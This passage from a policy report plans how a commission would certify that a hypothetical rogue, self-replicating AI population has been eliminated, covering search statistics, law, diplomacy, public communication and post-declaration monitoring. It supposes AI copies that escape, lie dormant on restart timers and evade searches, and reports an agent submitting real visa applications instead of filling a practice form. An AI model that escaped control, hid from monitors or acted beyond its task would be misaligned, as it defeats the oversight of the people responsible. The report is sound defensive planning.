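Most of the data on the cost of containment would come from the firms it hurts, which would gain by exaggerating their losses. Auditors can check sales and tax records, but not the damage that a surviving population might do. Comparing a precise cost with a vague risk could lead the commission to declare too early, so the auditors should publish both figures as ranges. Commissioners should use these figures only to decide whether another search is worth its cost, because the cost of the restrictions is no evidence about whether any copies remain.

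### Separating the finding from the decision to lift restrictions

If the commission only reports the chance that a rogue population has survived, elected officials have to decide whether a 4% risk is acceptable. They should make that choice because it involves weighing one group's losses against another's. Commissioners would also find it easier to report a low risk honestly if their signatures did not end the restrictions.

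The Iran emergency powers continued even though nobody disputed that the hostages were home, because the people who held the powers also decided when to give them up. A minister and an advisory commission could also each avoid responsibility for the decision, the minister by saying that she was waiting for the commission and the commissioners by saying that they only gave advice.

The law should therefore require the government to lift, narrow or renew each restriction within ten days of a new finding and publish its reasons. Any renewal beyond six months should need a legislative vote. The law would also have to stop the government from declaring a new emergency to keep the same restriction, as happened with the Russian uranium property.

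### The Heron outbreak without these rules

Suppose the commission in the invented Heron outbreak had been set up without these rules. The response team shuts down the last known copy on 2 June, and an election is due in September. By 1 July the commission has four clean searches of the cloud companies. Each has a sensitivity of 30%, so together they lower the chance that copies survive there only from 50% to 19%. The developer has already announced that Heron is gone. The commission votes six to three, in private, to declare elimination, and the government ends the identity checks on cloud rentals that day.

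On 20 July a dormant Wren copy restarts on a rented server and spreads. In August the three dissenters' terms end and the government replaces them. The response team finishes a second hunt in September, and the government brings back the identity checks. From 1 October the commission searches every two weeks, starting again from a 50% chance that Wren survives. The searches find nothing, but the members remember July and postpone their vote for a year.

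| Date | Without the rules | With the rules |
|---|---|---|
| 1 July | The commission declares elimination | Its published line is 1%, so it cannot make a declaration at 19% and reports "no indication" |
| 1 July | The government ends identity checks and cites the commission | The government can still end them, but only in its own name and with all nine members' estimates in public view |
| August | Three dissenters leave | They stay until the case closes |
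| 21 January | The commission postpones its vote after nine clean searches | It has to vote, and at 3.9% it reports "probably eliminated" |
| Late January | Identity checks continue | The government has ten days to respond, with the auditors' cost estimate in front of it, and narrows the checks |
| 1 October | The commission finally declares elimination | Narrow checks may remain, but only if the legislature has voted to renew them |

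Following the rules would not have revealed the dormant Wren copy in July. The copy would still have restarted, but the identity checks would probably have been in force and it would have had more trouble renting servers. The January decision also carries a 3.9% chance of error, so about one such decision in 26 would be wrong.

At $200 million every two weeks, keeping the full identity checks from 21 January to 1 October would cost about $3.6 billion. Adopting only the published criteria could cost more than having no rules, because the "eliminated" grade has to hold even if survivors are harder to find than the test copies. If each search had only a 10% chance of finding them, the commission would need 44 clean searches, which would take until late May of the following year. If the government could not relax the full checks before then, they would cost about $7 billion after 21 January.

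## Winning acceptance from governments and the public

If the commission in the Heron outbreak declared elimination, ministers at home would have to respond within ten days. Foreign governments would have no such duty, and nobody could make customers return to a cloud company that had hosted rogue copies.

### What a declaration would change in law

Domestically, the declaration's effect would depend on who had imposed each restriction. A ministry could withdraw its own order for identity checks on cloud rentals the same day, but a court order would take longer to undo. Under the draft federal bill that Anthropic backs, only federal judges in the District of Columbia could suspend a model, according to Truthout's *Anthropic Proposes AI Bill With 50-Death Threshold Before Models Can Be Halted*. If a court had suspended Heron under such a law, the developer would offer the declaration as evidence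 for lifting the suspension, and the judge could find it unconvincing.

Private parties would use the declaration too. An insurer that covers losses from a single event needs to know when the event ended. A company facing a lawsuit over a later break-in would cite the declaration to show that it had no reason to suspect its own servers. The commissioners should expect lawyers to read the wording for these purposes, whatever the commission meant by it.

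A declaration would have no legal force abroad unless a treaty gave it some. Suppose another government had blocked traffic from the country where Heron escaped. The World Trade Organization's agreement on services lets members restrict trade to protect their essential security interests, and gives them wide latitude in judging what those are. The foreign government could keep its block for years after the declaration, and the commission could influence it only through the quality of its evidence.

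### Fukushima and the seafood ban

The IAEA had strong evidence on Fukushima but still could not secure acceptance. After the 2011 meltdowns at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant, radioactive water accumulated in tanks on the site. In April 2021 Japan decided to purify the water, dilute it and release it gradually into the Pacific, and asked the IAEA to review the plan. In the *Director General's Foreword* to the agency's July 2023 report, Rafael Grossi concluded that the plan met international safety standards and would have a "negligible" radiological effect on people and the environment. He added that the decision was Japan's and that the agency neither recommended nor endorsed it.

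Japan began releasing treated water from the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant on 24 August 2023, and China banned all Japanese seafood. According to *Japan's Marine Product Exports in 2024*, Japan's marine exports to China fell from ¥87.1 billion in 2022 to ¥6.1 billion in 2024. The remaining exports were non-food goods such as pearls and koi carp.

China's Foreign Ministry attacked the IAEA's report on the day it appeared. In *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson's Remarks on the IAEA's Releasing of a Comprehensive Report* (2023), the ministry complained that the agency had released the report hastily and had not fully reflected the views of the experts who took part. It also objected that the agency had neither corroborated Japan's data nor considered whether the discharge was justified, and it quoted Grossi's disclaimer as a further reason to discount the finding. Separating the finding from the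 decision protects commissioners from political pressure at home, but it can also give foreign critics an argument.

Liu Senlin, who took part in the review, gave more detail in Xinhua's *IAEA expert* (2023). He said the experts had very little time to comment on the draft and no further discussion before publication, and he described the work as a peer review of information that Japan had supplied. Liu works for a Chinese nuclear institute and Xinhua is a state news agency, so his account does not independently support the ministry's. An organisation could easily answer most of these complaints by allowing more time for comments and publishing any disagreements.

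China and Japan reached an agreement in September 2024. According to the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *China and Japan Reach Agreement on Ocean Discharge of Fukushima Nuclear-Contaminated Water* (2024), participating countries could take their own samples and compare results between laboratories. China would then begin to adjust its ban "based on scientific evidence". The IAEA kept control of the process because the extra sampling took place within its existing framework.

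China and Japan each published their own version of the agreement. China's referred to "nuclear-contaminated water", and Japan's to "ALPS treated water", after the purification system. They agreed on who would test the water but not on what to call it. After a rogue AI outbreak, one government might insist on "the escaped American model" where another wrote "the Heron population". The commission should allow this as long as both accept the same list of searches.

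China partly lifted the ban on 29 June 2025. According to TRT World's *China partially lifts ban on seafood imports from Japan*, its customs authority said that international and Chinese sampling had found nothing abnormal, but products from ten prefectures, including Fukushima and Tokyo, stayed barred. A shipment of scallops arrived in early November, according to Caixin Global's *China Halts Japanese Seafood Imports Amid Diplomatic Row* (2025). On 7 November Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, told parliament that a Chinese attack on Taiwan could prompt a Japanese military response. Twelve days later China stopped the imports again.

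In *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Mao Ning's Regular Press Conference on November 19, 2025*, published by China's Foreign Ministry, Mao said that Japan had not provided promised technical materials, then that after Takaichi's remarks there would be no market for Japanese seafood in China anyway. A manager at a Japanese food company, quoted in Jiji Press' *15 years on*, called the seafood ban a diplomatic card with no scientific basis.

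Meanwhile the joint testing continued. In April 2026 the IAEA published results for water that laboratories from Belgium, China, South Korea, Russia and Switzerland had helped to collect. The results were consistent with the 2023 finding, according to the Japanese Foreign Ministry's *Publication of the Report on the Analytical Results of the Additional Measures* (2026). A Chinese laboratory also joined the tenth sampling mission that July, according to the ministry's *Additional Measures under the IAEA Framework* (2026). In November, Takaichi and President Xi Jinping shook hands at a summit in Shenzhen but held no talks, according to Hindustan Times' *How Japan PM's Taiwan remarks sparked a year-long rift with China*. The Rio Times' *Why Japan and China Are Locked in a Dispute* (2026) could not confirm whether the seafood ban still had any formal legal status.

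It is unclear how much the joint sampling contributed to the partial reopening in June 2025. It may have changed officials' minds, or it may have given them a respectable reason to do what they already wanted to do as relations improved. A certifying body should offer joint sampling in either case, because a government that has publicly doubted a finding needs a way to change its position. But even extensive sampling would not have protected the seafood trade from a dispute over Taiwan.

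The finding did not win over Japan's own fishing industry either. In August 2026 Masanobu Sakamoto, head of the national fisheries federation, repeated its opposition to any discharge without the understanding of fishermen and the public. Xinhua's *Opposition remains on 3rd anniversary of Japan's ocean discharge of nuclear wastewater* (2026) reports his complaints that lost markets had not fully recovered and that government support was insufficient. Fishermen lose money when buyers are afraid, even if the fish are safe. Fear could also drive customers away from a small cloud company with a clean certificate, so governments should plan to compensate firms that lose customers after an outbreak.

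Fukushima was also an easier case than a rogue AI outbreak would be. China could test seawater and fish itself, and laboratories can repeatedly measure the amount of a radioactive substance in a sample. A foreign government could search its own networks for Heron but would have to rely on others to search theirs.

### Syria's declared weapons

Syria joined the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in 2013 to ward off air strikes after a chemical attack near Damascus. It declared chemical weapons at 26 locations. A joint mission of the OPCW and the United Nations ran from October 2013 to September 2014 and, by the OPCW's account, verified the destruction of 13 facilities for making, mixing or loading the weapons. In June 2014 the mission announced that all of Syria's declared chemical materials had left the country or been destroyed (UN News, 2014). In January 2016 a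 contractor in Texas disposed of the last 75 cylinders of hydrogen fluoride, which according to the OPCW completed the destruction of "all chemical weapons declared by the Syrian Arab Republic".

The inspectors chose the word "declared" carefully. In the 2016 announcement their director-general, Ahmet Üzümcü, said they were still trying to clarify Syria's declaration and deal with the continuing use of toxic chemicals there. But the organisation's spokesman told reporters, "One hundred percent has been destroyed", and The New Arab ran the story as *Syria's chemical weapon stash '100 percent destroyed'* (2016). Fox News's headline referred to the final remnants of Syria's arsenal, although its article kept the word "declared". The US secretary of state, John Kerry, had already dropped the word in July 2014, when he said on television that 100 per cent of the chemical weapons were out.

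In April 2017 a sarin attack on the town of Khan Shaykhun killed more than 80 people. Investigators from the United Nations and the OPCW blamed the Syrian government. Russia, Syria's ally, rejected their finding and vetoed the renewal of their mandate that November.

The inspectors got better access only after Bashar al-Assad's government fell in December 2024. In May 2026 they reported dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets, and they suspected about 100 sites beyond the original 26 (Associated Press, *Watchdog says dozens of Assad-era chemical weapons found in Syria*, 2026). *Syria says Assad-era chemical weapons remnants found* (Karabacak, 2026) lists 54 aerial bombs like those used in a 2017 attack on Latamneh and 25 munitions like those fired at Eastern Ghouta in 2013. The UN's disarmament chief told the Security Council that this was a "momentous discovery" (Global Issues, *Undeclared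 chemical weapons found in Syria*, 2026). By September the OPCW had confirmed the destruction of at least 42 aerial bombs, the first such work since 2014 (Al-Monitor, *Syria destroys 42 bombs in chemical stockpile purge*, 2026). In November its new director-general, Sabrina Dallafior, praised the new government's cooperation, according to Syria's state news agency (Ibrahim, *OPCW commends Syria's cooperation in destroying chemical weapons from ousted regime*, 2026).

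The formal statements of 2014 and 2016 were true, but Syria had written the list against which the inspectors measured progress, so "100 per cent" covered only the weapons it had chosen to declare. A cloud company's inventory of its data centres could mislead a certifying body in the same way. The commission should therefore never publish a percentage whose denominator came only from the organisation under inspection. It should also publish how many servers its own staff found that were missing from the inventories. If random visits to 20 companies turned up three unlisted clusters of graphics processors, readers could better judge how far to trust the inventories.

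### What a rival government would ask for

Suppose Heron had escaped from an American company and its copies had spread to China. Chinese officials would probably make the same demands they made over Fukushima, starting with a place for their own experts. The commission could give them seats on search teams, but the United States would be reluctant to let Chinese engineers into its data centres, and China would be reluctant to admit American engineers. The IAEA and the OPCW handle this by letting a country reject individual inspectors before any visit. The commission could copy this rule but limit rejections so that a government could not keep out everyone from a rival state.

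The raw data would be harder to share. At Fukushima, laboratories analysed portions of the same water. Investigators could give every country an exact copy of an infected disk, which is a better basis for comparison than any water sample, but the disk might hold a working rogue AI, stolen passwords and customers' files. A rival government could study the attack methods on it, or run the AI. The commission could instead keep the disks at a neutral laboratory, where each country's experts could examine them but not remove them. Governments could take home lists of hashes, network addresses and dates to check against their own records.

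Governments should be able to object to a declaration but not veto it. Russia was able to end the investigators' work in Syria because their mandate needed the Security Council's approval. A government that disputes a draft declaration could have seven days to submit its reasons, and the commission would have to answer them in the published text. China and the United States could try to settle some objections privately through their AI dialogue. A seven-day delay might still cost hundreds of millions of dollars if heavy restrictions were in force, so the commission should share its search results as they arrive and reserve the final week for disputes about the conclusion.

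The rival would also want to know whether somebody had released the population on purpose. Intelligence services break into servers and install software on them, and the company that built an agent and that company's government would be best placed to say that it acted alone. In a case Hoefer describes, an Anthropic model that was supposed to fill out a practice form submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to a live US State Department website, and Anthropic itself reported the incident to the government. If the website had belonged to China's foreign ministry, officials there might have suspected an intelligence operation. The US guidance on such incidents distinguishes actions that nobody instructed from those that an adversary directed, but foreign officials would have no reason to accept an American agency's decision about which one had occurred.

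This suspicion has some basis. Because controlled copies don't count as rogue, a declaration could be true while a government secretly ran hundreds of them as a weapon. The response team could also have thoroughly cleared its own country's networks but left copies running in a rival's. A foreign intelligence service might see even the four laboratory copies in the strong Heron declaration as a retained stockpile.

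The commission could reduce suspicion by reporting separately on whether it found signs of human direction, such as commands sent from outside the population. It could let foreign experts inspect the laboratory copies. It could also ask each government to state in writing that it was running no copies, though Syria's false declaration about its chemical weapons shows how little such a statement proves. The commission cannot show that no intelligence service has a secret copy, so it should say that its finding does not cover secret copies.

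### Safe air and safe beef

Governments have specialists to read the annexes, but most people would learn of a declaration from a headline or a minister's broadcast and would have to decide whether to believe it.

On 18 September 2001, a week after the attack on the World Trade Center, the head of the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), Christine Todd Whitman, told New Yorkers that their air was safe to breathe. In August 2003, the agency's inspector general, its internal watchdog, found that the EPA had not had enough data to say so. The agency lacked monitoring results for several pollutants, including particulate matter. The inspector general also found that the White House Council on Environmental Quality had persuaded the EPA to add reassuring statements to its early press releases and delete cautionary ones.

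Thousands of people who worked in the dust later became ill. Whitman has maintained that she was talking about the air in lower Manhattan generally and had urged workers on the rubble to wear respirators. If so, many people wrongly took her statement to cover the rubble as well. Similarly, if a minister announced that "the cloud is clean", owners of home devices could think that their devices were clean too.

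The British government's assurances about beef took longer to prove wrong. Bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE), a fatal brain disease, appeared in British cattle in the 1980s. In 1989 an expert committee judged the risk to humans remote, but warned that the consequences would be extremely serious if that judgement was wrong. Ministers repeated the judgement far more often than the warning. In May 1990 the agriculture minister, John Gummer, offered his four-year-old daughter a beefburger in front of television cameras. On 20 March 1996 the government announced that BSE had probably infected people. The human form of the disease has killed 178 people in the United Kingdom.

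Lord Phillips's public inquiry into BSE found in October 2000 that the government had not lied, because officials believed the risk to humans was remote. They were so anxious to prevent an alarmist overreaction that they ran a campaign of reassurance, which the inquiry called a mistake. When the truth came out, people felt betrayed and trusted the government less on other risks too.

An independent commission with control of its own text would have prevented most of what the inspector general criticised in New York. It might not have prevented the BSE failure, which did not require anyone to suppress a finding. The committee's caveat got less attention each time somebody summarised its advice. The commission should therefore state the main reason it might be wrong in the same sentence as its conclusion, so that a journalist quoting the conclusion would have to cut the caveat deliberately.

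### Whether admitting doubt lowers trust

Officials often leave out uncertainty because they fear that admitting it will make people trust them less. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden, Freeman and colleagues, 2020) tested this in five experiments with 5,780 participants, including one on the BBC News website. Some participants read a plain figure, such as a number of unemployed people, and others read the figure with its uncertainty, given either as a numerical range or as a statement that the true figure might be somewhat higher or lower.

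Participants noticed the uncertainty, but their trust in the numbers and in the source fell only slightly, and mostly when the researchers described the uncertainty in words instead of giving a range. This is a reason for a commission to say "about a 4% chance that copies survive" rather than "some uncertainty remains", which leaves readers to guess how large the doubt is.

Vaccine messaging is a closer parallel to an all-clear, because officials want people to act on the message. *Transparent communication about negative features of COVID-19 vaccines decreases acceptance but increases trust* (Petersen, Bor, Jørgensen and Lindholt, 2021) reports experiments with more than 13,000 Americans and Danes, who read either a vague, reassuring description of a vaccine or one that disclosed its good or bad features. Disclosing bad features made people less willing to take the vaccine but increased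 their trust in health authorities. The vague description did not make people more willing, and it lowered trust and strengthened belief in conspiracy theories.

A declaration that admitted a 4% risk might make people slower to reconnect their devices. That delay would be a real drawback, although a temporary one if the risk kept falling. The commission should accept the delay because it would need the public's trust again if the population returned.

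Neither experiment measured what happens when a confident statement turns out to be wrong. *Model uncertainty, political contestation, and public trust in science* (Kreps and Kriner, 2020) came closer, with five experiments on COVID-19 projections involving more than 6,000 Americans. Downplaying uncertainty could raise support in the short term, but a later reversal could weaken that effect or even reduce trust in science. All of these participants read short texts in a survey. People whose electricity had failed or whose bank had closed for a week might respond quite differently.

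### Hoax or cover-up

The commission would start with little public trust. Pew Research Center's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (2025) found that 59% of American adults had little or no confidence in companies to develop and use AI responsibly, and 62% had little or no confidence in the government to regulate it effectively. The survey was done in August 2024, before the 2026 break-ins. Fortune (November 2025) called AI one of the least trusted technologies in modern history. People who distrust companies and regulators on AI might still believe a particular finding, but a joint appearance by a minister and the developer's chief executive would probably reassure few of them.

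Public distrust also extends to both AI and warnings about it. *Trump Reveals If He's Looking at AI Controls* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that in July, after the attack on Hugging Face, President Trump said, "We're looking at controls", though he worried about falling behind China. He later called himself "the Hoax Buster" and described fears that AI would take over and destroy the world as a hoax, according to Truthout. His former AI adviser, David Sacks, had blamed public distrust of AI on a "Doomer Industrial Complex" funded by wealthy donors. In September, Nvidia's head, Jensen Huang, argued that there was so much talk about cybersecurity because the industry was about to launch products, as Axios' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang* (2026) reports.

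Other people fear that officials and companies understate the danger. Jacob Coxon, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, said on Fox News that self-improving systems could become capable of taking over the world by the end of the decade. The Daily Wire quoted him in a commentary that dismissed such warnings as hysteria. The critics of the METR investigation complained more specifically that a company with a stake in the outcome had controlled what outsiders saw.

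Both suspicions have some basis. Security companies sell more when people are afraid, and the EPA's press releases show that officials sometimes remove warnings under pressure.

Someone who considers the threat a hoax would interpret any declaration to fit that belief. They would conclude that the population was never dangerous if the commission quickly found it gone, and that officials were inventing work for themselves if the finding took a year. Someone who expects a cover-up would treat "eliminated" as a political favour and "probably eliminated" as an admission that copies were still running. Calculating a lower probability that copies survived would not persuade either of them, because they doubt the people who calculated it.

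More concrete evidence might persuade some sceptics. For those who suspect a hoax, the commission could publish a list of affected organisations willing to confirm the damage, and the dates their own staff found the copies. Independent laboratories could demonstrate a captured copy to journalists, with the replication code removed. People who suspect a cover-up would care more about which networks nobody had searched, why some commissioners dissented and what redactions companies had requested.

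The commission's record would matter as much as any of this. An all-clear should persuade a listener only to the extent that the speaker would be more likely to give it if the population were gone than if it weren't. Suppose a minister would give it 95% of the time if the population were gone and 90% of the time if it weren't. A listener who began with even odds should then be only 51% confident that the population is gone. If the commission's figures were 95% and 5%, the same listener should be 95% confident.

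People can see whether a commission has ever withheld a finding that a government wanted, even though they can't observe these percentages directly. An "eliminated" grade would be more believable from a commission that had first published several "no indication" grades. Practice exercises could also help if the commission published the cases in which its searches missed planted test copies.

A government whose president had called the threat a hoax might refuse to acknowledge the outbreak, or might lift restrictions without waiting for a finding. The commission would then have to publish without the government's help, so it needs a legal right to do so.

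### The text and how to present it

The commission would publish the full text with its annexes, as in the strong Heron declaration, and a short statement in plain language. It should give both to every affected government at the same hour, along with the search results in a form that outside researchers can load and check. Professional translators should prepare the translations beforehand, and specialists who speak each language should confirm that they keep the conditions on the finding.

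The short statement should avoid "safe", which people would hear as a promise about their own situation, and should instead answer what they are likely to ask. If the commission had just graded the 38 cloud companies "probably eliminated", at a 3.9% chance of survival, the answers might be:

| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| Is it gone? | Probably, from the 38 cloud companies we searched. There is about a 1 in 25 chance that at least one copy survives there. |
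| What about my television box? | We can't tell you yet. We have checked only the home devices that we knew were infected. |
| Why might you be wrong? | The surviving copies may be harder to find than the test copies we used to measure our searches. |
| Did everyone agree? | The vote was seven to two. All nine estimates and both dissents are on our website. |
| Who decides when the checks end? | The government, within ten days. We do not advise it on how much risk is acceptable. |
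| What should I do now? | Leave the block on remote connections in place, and call your internet provider if it has contacted you. |

The chair should present the finding with one of the dissenters, at the commission's own premises, and take questions from journalists until they have no more. Ministers should speak afterwards, somewhere else, about what they intend to do. The developer's executives should not appear at either event. The engineers who searched the networks would answer questions about the search better than the commissioners, if they have had some practice explaining it.

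The commission should also prepare to be misquoted. Its press officers could send newspapers a suggested headline that states the scope, such as "Heron probably gone from 38 cloud companies". They should publicly correct politicians, including ministers who support the commission, as quickly as they correct journalists. If the president announced that Heron was gone from the world, the chair should say within the hour that the commission had not found this.

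## Watching for a return and withdrawing a declaration

A commission that declares elimination at a 1% chance of survival should expect to be wrong about once in every hundred declarations. Monitoring has to continue afterwards, both to catch any surviving population early and to notice copies arriving from networks the declaration did not cover. Continued testing probably limited the harm when Ebola reappeared in Liberia after the country was first declared free of it.

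The commission that certified smallpox eradication in December 1979 also wrote 19 recommendations for the following years, and the World Health Assembly adopted all of them when it declared smallpox eradicated on 8 May 1980. According to *Post-Eradication Operations*, a chapter of the history *Smallpox and Its Eradication*, the commission expected that certification alone would not keep the public confident. The commission then dissolved, and a six-member committee drawn from it met almost every year until 1986 to oversee the post-eradication work.

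### Monitoring at a stated level

A declaration should state the chance that monitoring would find a returning population before it reached a given size. In the earlier example, a lone survivor doubles every month and each search has a 2% chance of finding any given copy. If monitors searched once a month, successive searches would face 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64 copies, giving 127 chances to find one. The probability of missing them all would be 0.98¹²⁷, or about 8%, so the commission could state a 92% chance of detection by the time the population reached 64 copies. If budget cuts reduced the 2% to 0.2%, the chance of detection would not pass 90% until four months later, when the population had reached 1,024 copies.

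Monitoring also has to keep pace with growth. A population that doubled every day would grow from one copy to about a thousand in ten days, which could all happen between two monthly searches. Cloud companies would need continuous automatic checks, while monthly searches might be enough for slow replicators on home devices.

The search law proposed earlier would end the commission's powers at the declaration, so monitoring needs a narrower legal basis. Large cloud companies could have a duty to keep scanning stored files and scheduled tasks for the named population and report matches. A surviving copy could read the search terms the commission would already have published, so the commission should give the companies some new ones in confidence.

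These duties should expire after perhaps two years unless the commission gives reasons to extend them. The smallpox programme ended its precautions one at a time. The WHO spent about $24,000 a year storing and testing enough vaccine for some 300 million people, until the committee advised in 1986 that it no longer needed a global reserve.

### Reports and rewards

Companies that rent out servers, provide internet connections, develop AI or sell security software should have to report a suspected copy within 24 hours. Anyone else should be free to report one. The commission would enter every report in a public register, with the result of the investigation.

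The WHO kept such a register for smallpox. Between 1980 and 1986 it recorded 131 reports, mostly from the public, tourists, doctors and journalists, and all were false alarms. Chickenpox accounted for 54, measles for 19 and other skin diseases for 16. The remaining 42 were mistakes by the news media. *Post-Eradication Operations* considers it highly likely that, without these investigations, some rumours would have damaged confidence in the declaration and perhaps restarted mass vaccination.

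In 1978 the WHO offered $1,000 for reporting a confirmed case of smallpox, and it ended the reward when it certified eradication. An AI commission should keep its reward running after the declaration. Smallpox caused a visible rash, but a technician who finds a rogue copy on an employer's server may be the only person who knows about it, and the employer may want it kept quiet.

Guinea worm programmes still pay rewards, with mixed results. *Lessons learned for surveillance strategies for trachoma elimination*, a literature review, cites suggestions that a reward helped expose Chad's 2010 outbreak. It also cites 528 rumours in Nigeria in 2008, none of them true, and found no trials of whether rewards work. Even so, checking 528 false reports of rogue AI at, say, $5,000 each would cost about $2.6 million, far less than the $50 million assumed earlier for one full search.

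Fraud is a bigger problem for AI than for guinea worm, because a person could install a copy and then report it for the reward. The commission should pay only after it has confirmed that the copy belongs to the population and that the claimant had no part in installing it.

### Copies kept for research

Scientists would want to keep some captured copies, partly to compare with suspected rogue AIs found later. Smallpox shows why someone must list and inspect these copies. The last natural case occurred in Somalia in October 1977. The next year Janet Parker, a photographer at the University of Birmingham's medical school in England, caught smallpox that had escaped from a laboratory there. She died on 11 September 1978. Her mother also caught it but survived. Mortimer (2018) describes the research group as small and underfunded, and thinks in hindsight that it should already have abandoned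 the work. How the virus reached Parker is still disputed.

The WHO had begun counting stocks of the smallpox virus before the Birmingham infection. *Potential Sources for a Return of Smallpox*, another chapter of the same history, describes how WHO staff wrote to governments and 823 laboratories in 1975, and searched the medical literature for papers by anyone who had worked with the virus. The number of laboratories known to hold it fell from 75 in 1975 to seven in December 1979 and two by 1984. Those two stocks, in the United States and Russia, still exist. Grant's *WHO punts on smallpox* reports that the WHO originally planned to have them destroyed in 1993.

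South Africa was the last other country to give up its stock of smallpox virus. Its officials feared that political isolation would leave them unable to diagnose a new case. They agreed to destroy the virus in 1983, after a scientist based in Britain gave them fragments of its DNA that could not reproduce. A laboratory that only needs to recognise members of a rogue population could likewise keep the harness code with the copying functions removed.

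A register of research copies should name each copy's custodian, purpose and expiry date. The commission should put a distinctive, harmless mark in each copy so that investigators can trace an escaped copy to the laboratory responsible. It should inspect the laboratories and keep the copies on machines with no outside connection.

No register would list every private collection. In northern China, people who practised variolation (deliberate infection with material from smallpox patients) kept scabs with honey in sealed jars and renewed the virus each year by infecting relatives. They caused outbreaks in the 1960s, the first about six years after the area's last reported cases. The WHO did not learn of them until 1984.

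### The 2016 polio vaccine change

Removing protection can cause harm even when the certificate behind the decision is correct. Over two weeks in April 2016, seven months after the polio commission certified the eradication of wild type 2 virus, 155 countries and territories stopped using oral vaccine that contained type 2, to prevent the vaccine itself from causing outbreaks. Children born afterwards had little defence against catching and spreading any type 2 virus that remained.

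Early reviews were favourable. Roland Sutter, then at the WHO, called the switch a major achievement in *Study shows “the switch” was a success*. But Molodecky and Sutter (2024) judged it a failure in *Evaluation of the 2016 switch from tOPV to bOPV*. Vaccine-derived type 2 virus had paralysed more than 3,300 children in 43 countries since the switch, compared with 318 cases in 15 countries in the six years before it. Responding to the outbreaks had cost over $1.8 billion.

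For two years the change had looked safe, with infections in only four countries. Cases then rose from 84 in the third year to 544 in the fourth and more than 1,000 in the fifth, as children without immunity accumulated. Molodecky and Sutter mainly blame responses that were too slow and too small, and leaders who did not recognise how serious the problem was becoming. Pakistan and Syria quickly stopped their early outbreaks with large vaccination campaigns, but Nigeria and the Democratic Republic of the Congo did not, and the virus spread to neighbouring countries. For 44% of detections in the fourth year, the next campaign came more than three months later.

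The emergency vaccine also started new outbreaks, including 22 of the 26 distinct ones that laboratories identified in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. *Vaccine-Preventable Disease Control in the WHO African Region* reports that paralysis from vaccine-derived viruses there fell by more than 90% between 2022 and 2025, though outbreaks continue.

Lifting containment after a rogue AI outbreak could create a similar delayed risk. Companies would stop checking customers, and people would connect new devices that had the flaws the response team had fixed on old ones. Two years without an outbreak would not prove that lifting the restrictions had been safe. For the next vaccine withdrawal, Molodecky and Sutter suggest first proving that the programme can stop outbreaks within six months and defining success and failure, then starting with low-risk regions and reviewing progress every three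 months. Governments could lift containment the same way, with shorter deadlines.

The comparison is weaker for seeding new outbreaks, because lifting identity checks does not create rogue copies. A closer parallel would be a response team losing control of one of the autonomous AI agents it was using to hunt the population.

### Guinea worm in Cameroon

Cameroon reported no guinea worm after 1997, and the WHO certified it free of the disease in 2007. Health workers kept sending suspicious worms to laboratories. *Not every worm wrapped around a stick is a guinea worm* describes one from almost a decade later that turned out to be another parasite.

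In 2019 a guinea worm emerged from a woman whose village was about a mile from Chad. *Progress Toward Global Eradication of Dracunculiasis, January 2019–June 2020* concluded that she had probably caught it in Chad, although *A One Health Approach for Guinea Worm Disease Control* describes the origin as unclear. One imported case would not have contradicted her country's certificate, which concerns transmission inside the country. Guinea worm programmes therefore count imported and indigenous infections separately.

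But the worm became established in Cameroon again. Infected dogs crossed from Chad, and a slow response let local transmission resume, according to Hopkins, Weiss and colleagues (2026) in *Progress Toward Eradication of Dracunculiasis (Guinea Worm Disease)*. Cameroon found 310 infected animals in 2024 and 398 in the first half of 2025, but no human cases in either period. Hopkins and colleagues now list it among six countries with indigenous transmission. Some of them work for the charity that leads the campaign, but they published both the return and the reason for it, which makes their other figures easier to trust.

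A certifying body could record an imported rogue copy in the same open way. But if that copy has installed others on the network it reached, the commission should treat the network as infected and lower its grade, even though the first copy came from elsewhere.

### How to withdraw a declaration

1. Anyone, including a rival government or an anonymous employee, reports a suspect copy. The commission registers the report that day, and whoever controls the machine must preserve its records.
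2. Within 24 hours, specialists look for a presumptive match, such as the old harness code or a known stolen account. Restrictions do not return before they find one. The WHO similarly told countries not to vaccinate until an experienced doctor had examined the patient and an electron microscope had shown poxvirus particles. If restrictions had returned with every report in the smallpox register, they would have done so about every three weeks.
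3. Two laboratories, independent of each other and of the response team, compare the suspect's weights, harness, accounts and machine history with the records of the eliminated population.
4. The commission gives a provisional ruling within 72 hours of the presumptive match and a final one within two weeks. If it misses the first deadline, the declaration is automatically suspended for the affected network.
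5. Once a declaration is suspended, the government may restore restrictions for two weeks on that network and any others closely connected to it. It extends them to more networks if investigators find linked copies there.
6. The commission publishes its ruling and reasons, and a full vote decides whether to withdraw the declaration.

These deadlines are much shorter than those of the smallpox programme, which resolved about 70% of its reports within two months. CDC's *Post-Smallpox Eradication Surveillance* describes a newspaper report of smallpox in a Nigerian prison in November 1982. A local medical officer diagnosed chickenpox by mid-December, but the laboratory confirmed the diagnosis only about ten weeks after the article. A rogue population could spread to several countries in that time.

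The ruling depends on where the suspect came from:

| Finding | Effect on the declaration |
|---|---|
| Lawful user or unrelated program | It stands, and the register records a false alarm |
| New release from published weights, with no link to the old population | It stands, and the commission opens a new incident |
| Escape of a registered research copy | It stands for its date, but the laboratory loses its copies and the commission opens a new incident |
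| Member that arrived later from a network outside the declaration | It stands for its date, but the network's current grade falls if the copy has spread there |
| Member already present and running, or set to restart, on the evidence date | The commission withdraws it for that network and reviews similar ones |
| Copy of unknown parentage | The commission suspends it for that network until investigators explain the copy |

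The government needs to be able to restore restrictions quickly. Cloud companies should keep their identity-check systems working and test them every year. The WHO's smallpox vaccine reserve shows why testing matters. Its store in New Delhi could not hold the right temperature and flooded during heavy rain, which ruined the liquid used to prepare the vaccine. Staff moved the vaccine to Geneva in 1984.

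If the commission was wrong, it should say so before it explains why. Suppose that in December engineers found a surviving member of the Heron population at one of the 38 cloud companies in the declaration. The commission might write:

> On 1 September we concluded that no member of the Heron population was running or set to restart itself at 38 cloud companies. We were wrong about one company, where a timer set in May restarted a copy on 9 December. Our searches missed it because the company had left a backup system off its inventory. We have withdrawn our finding for that company and suspended our findings for four others that share the system. Our findings for the other 33 stand.

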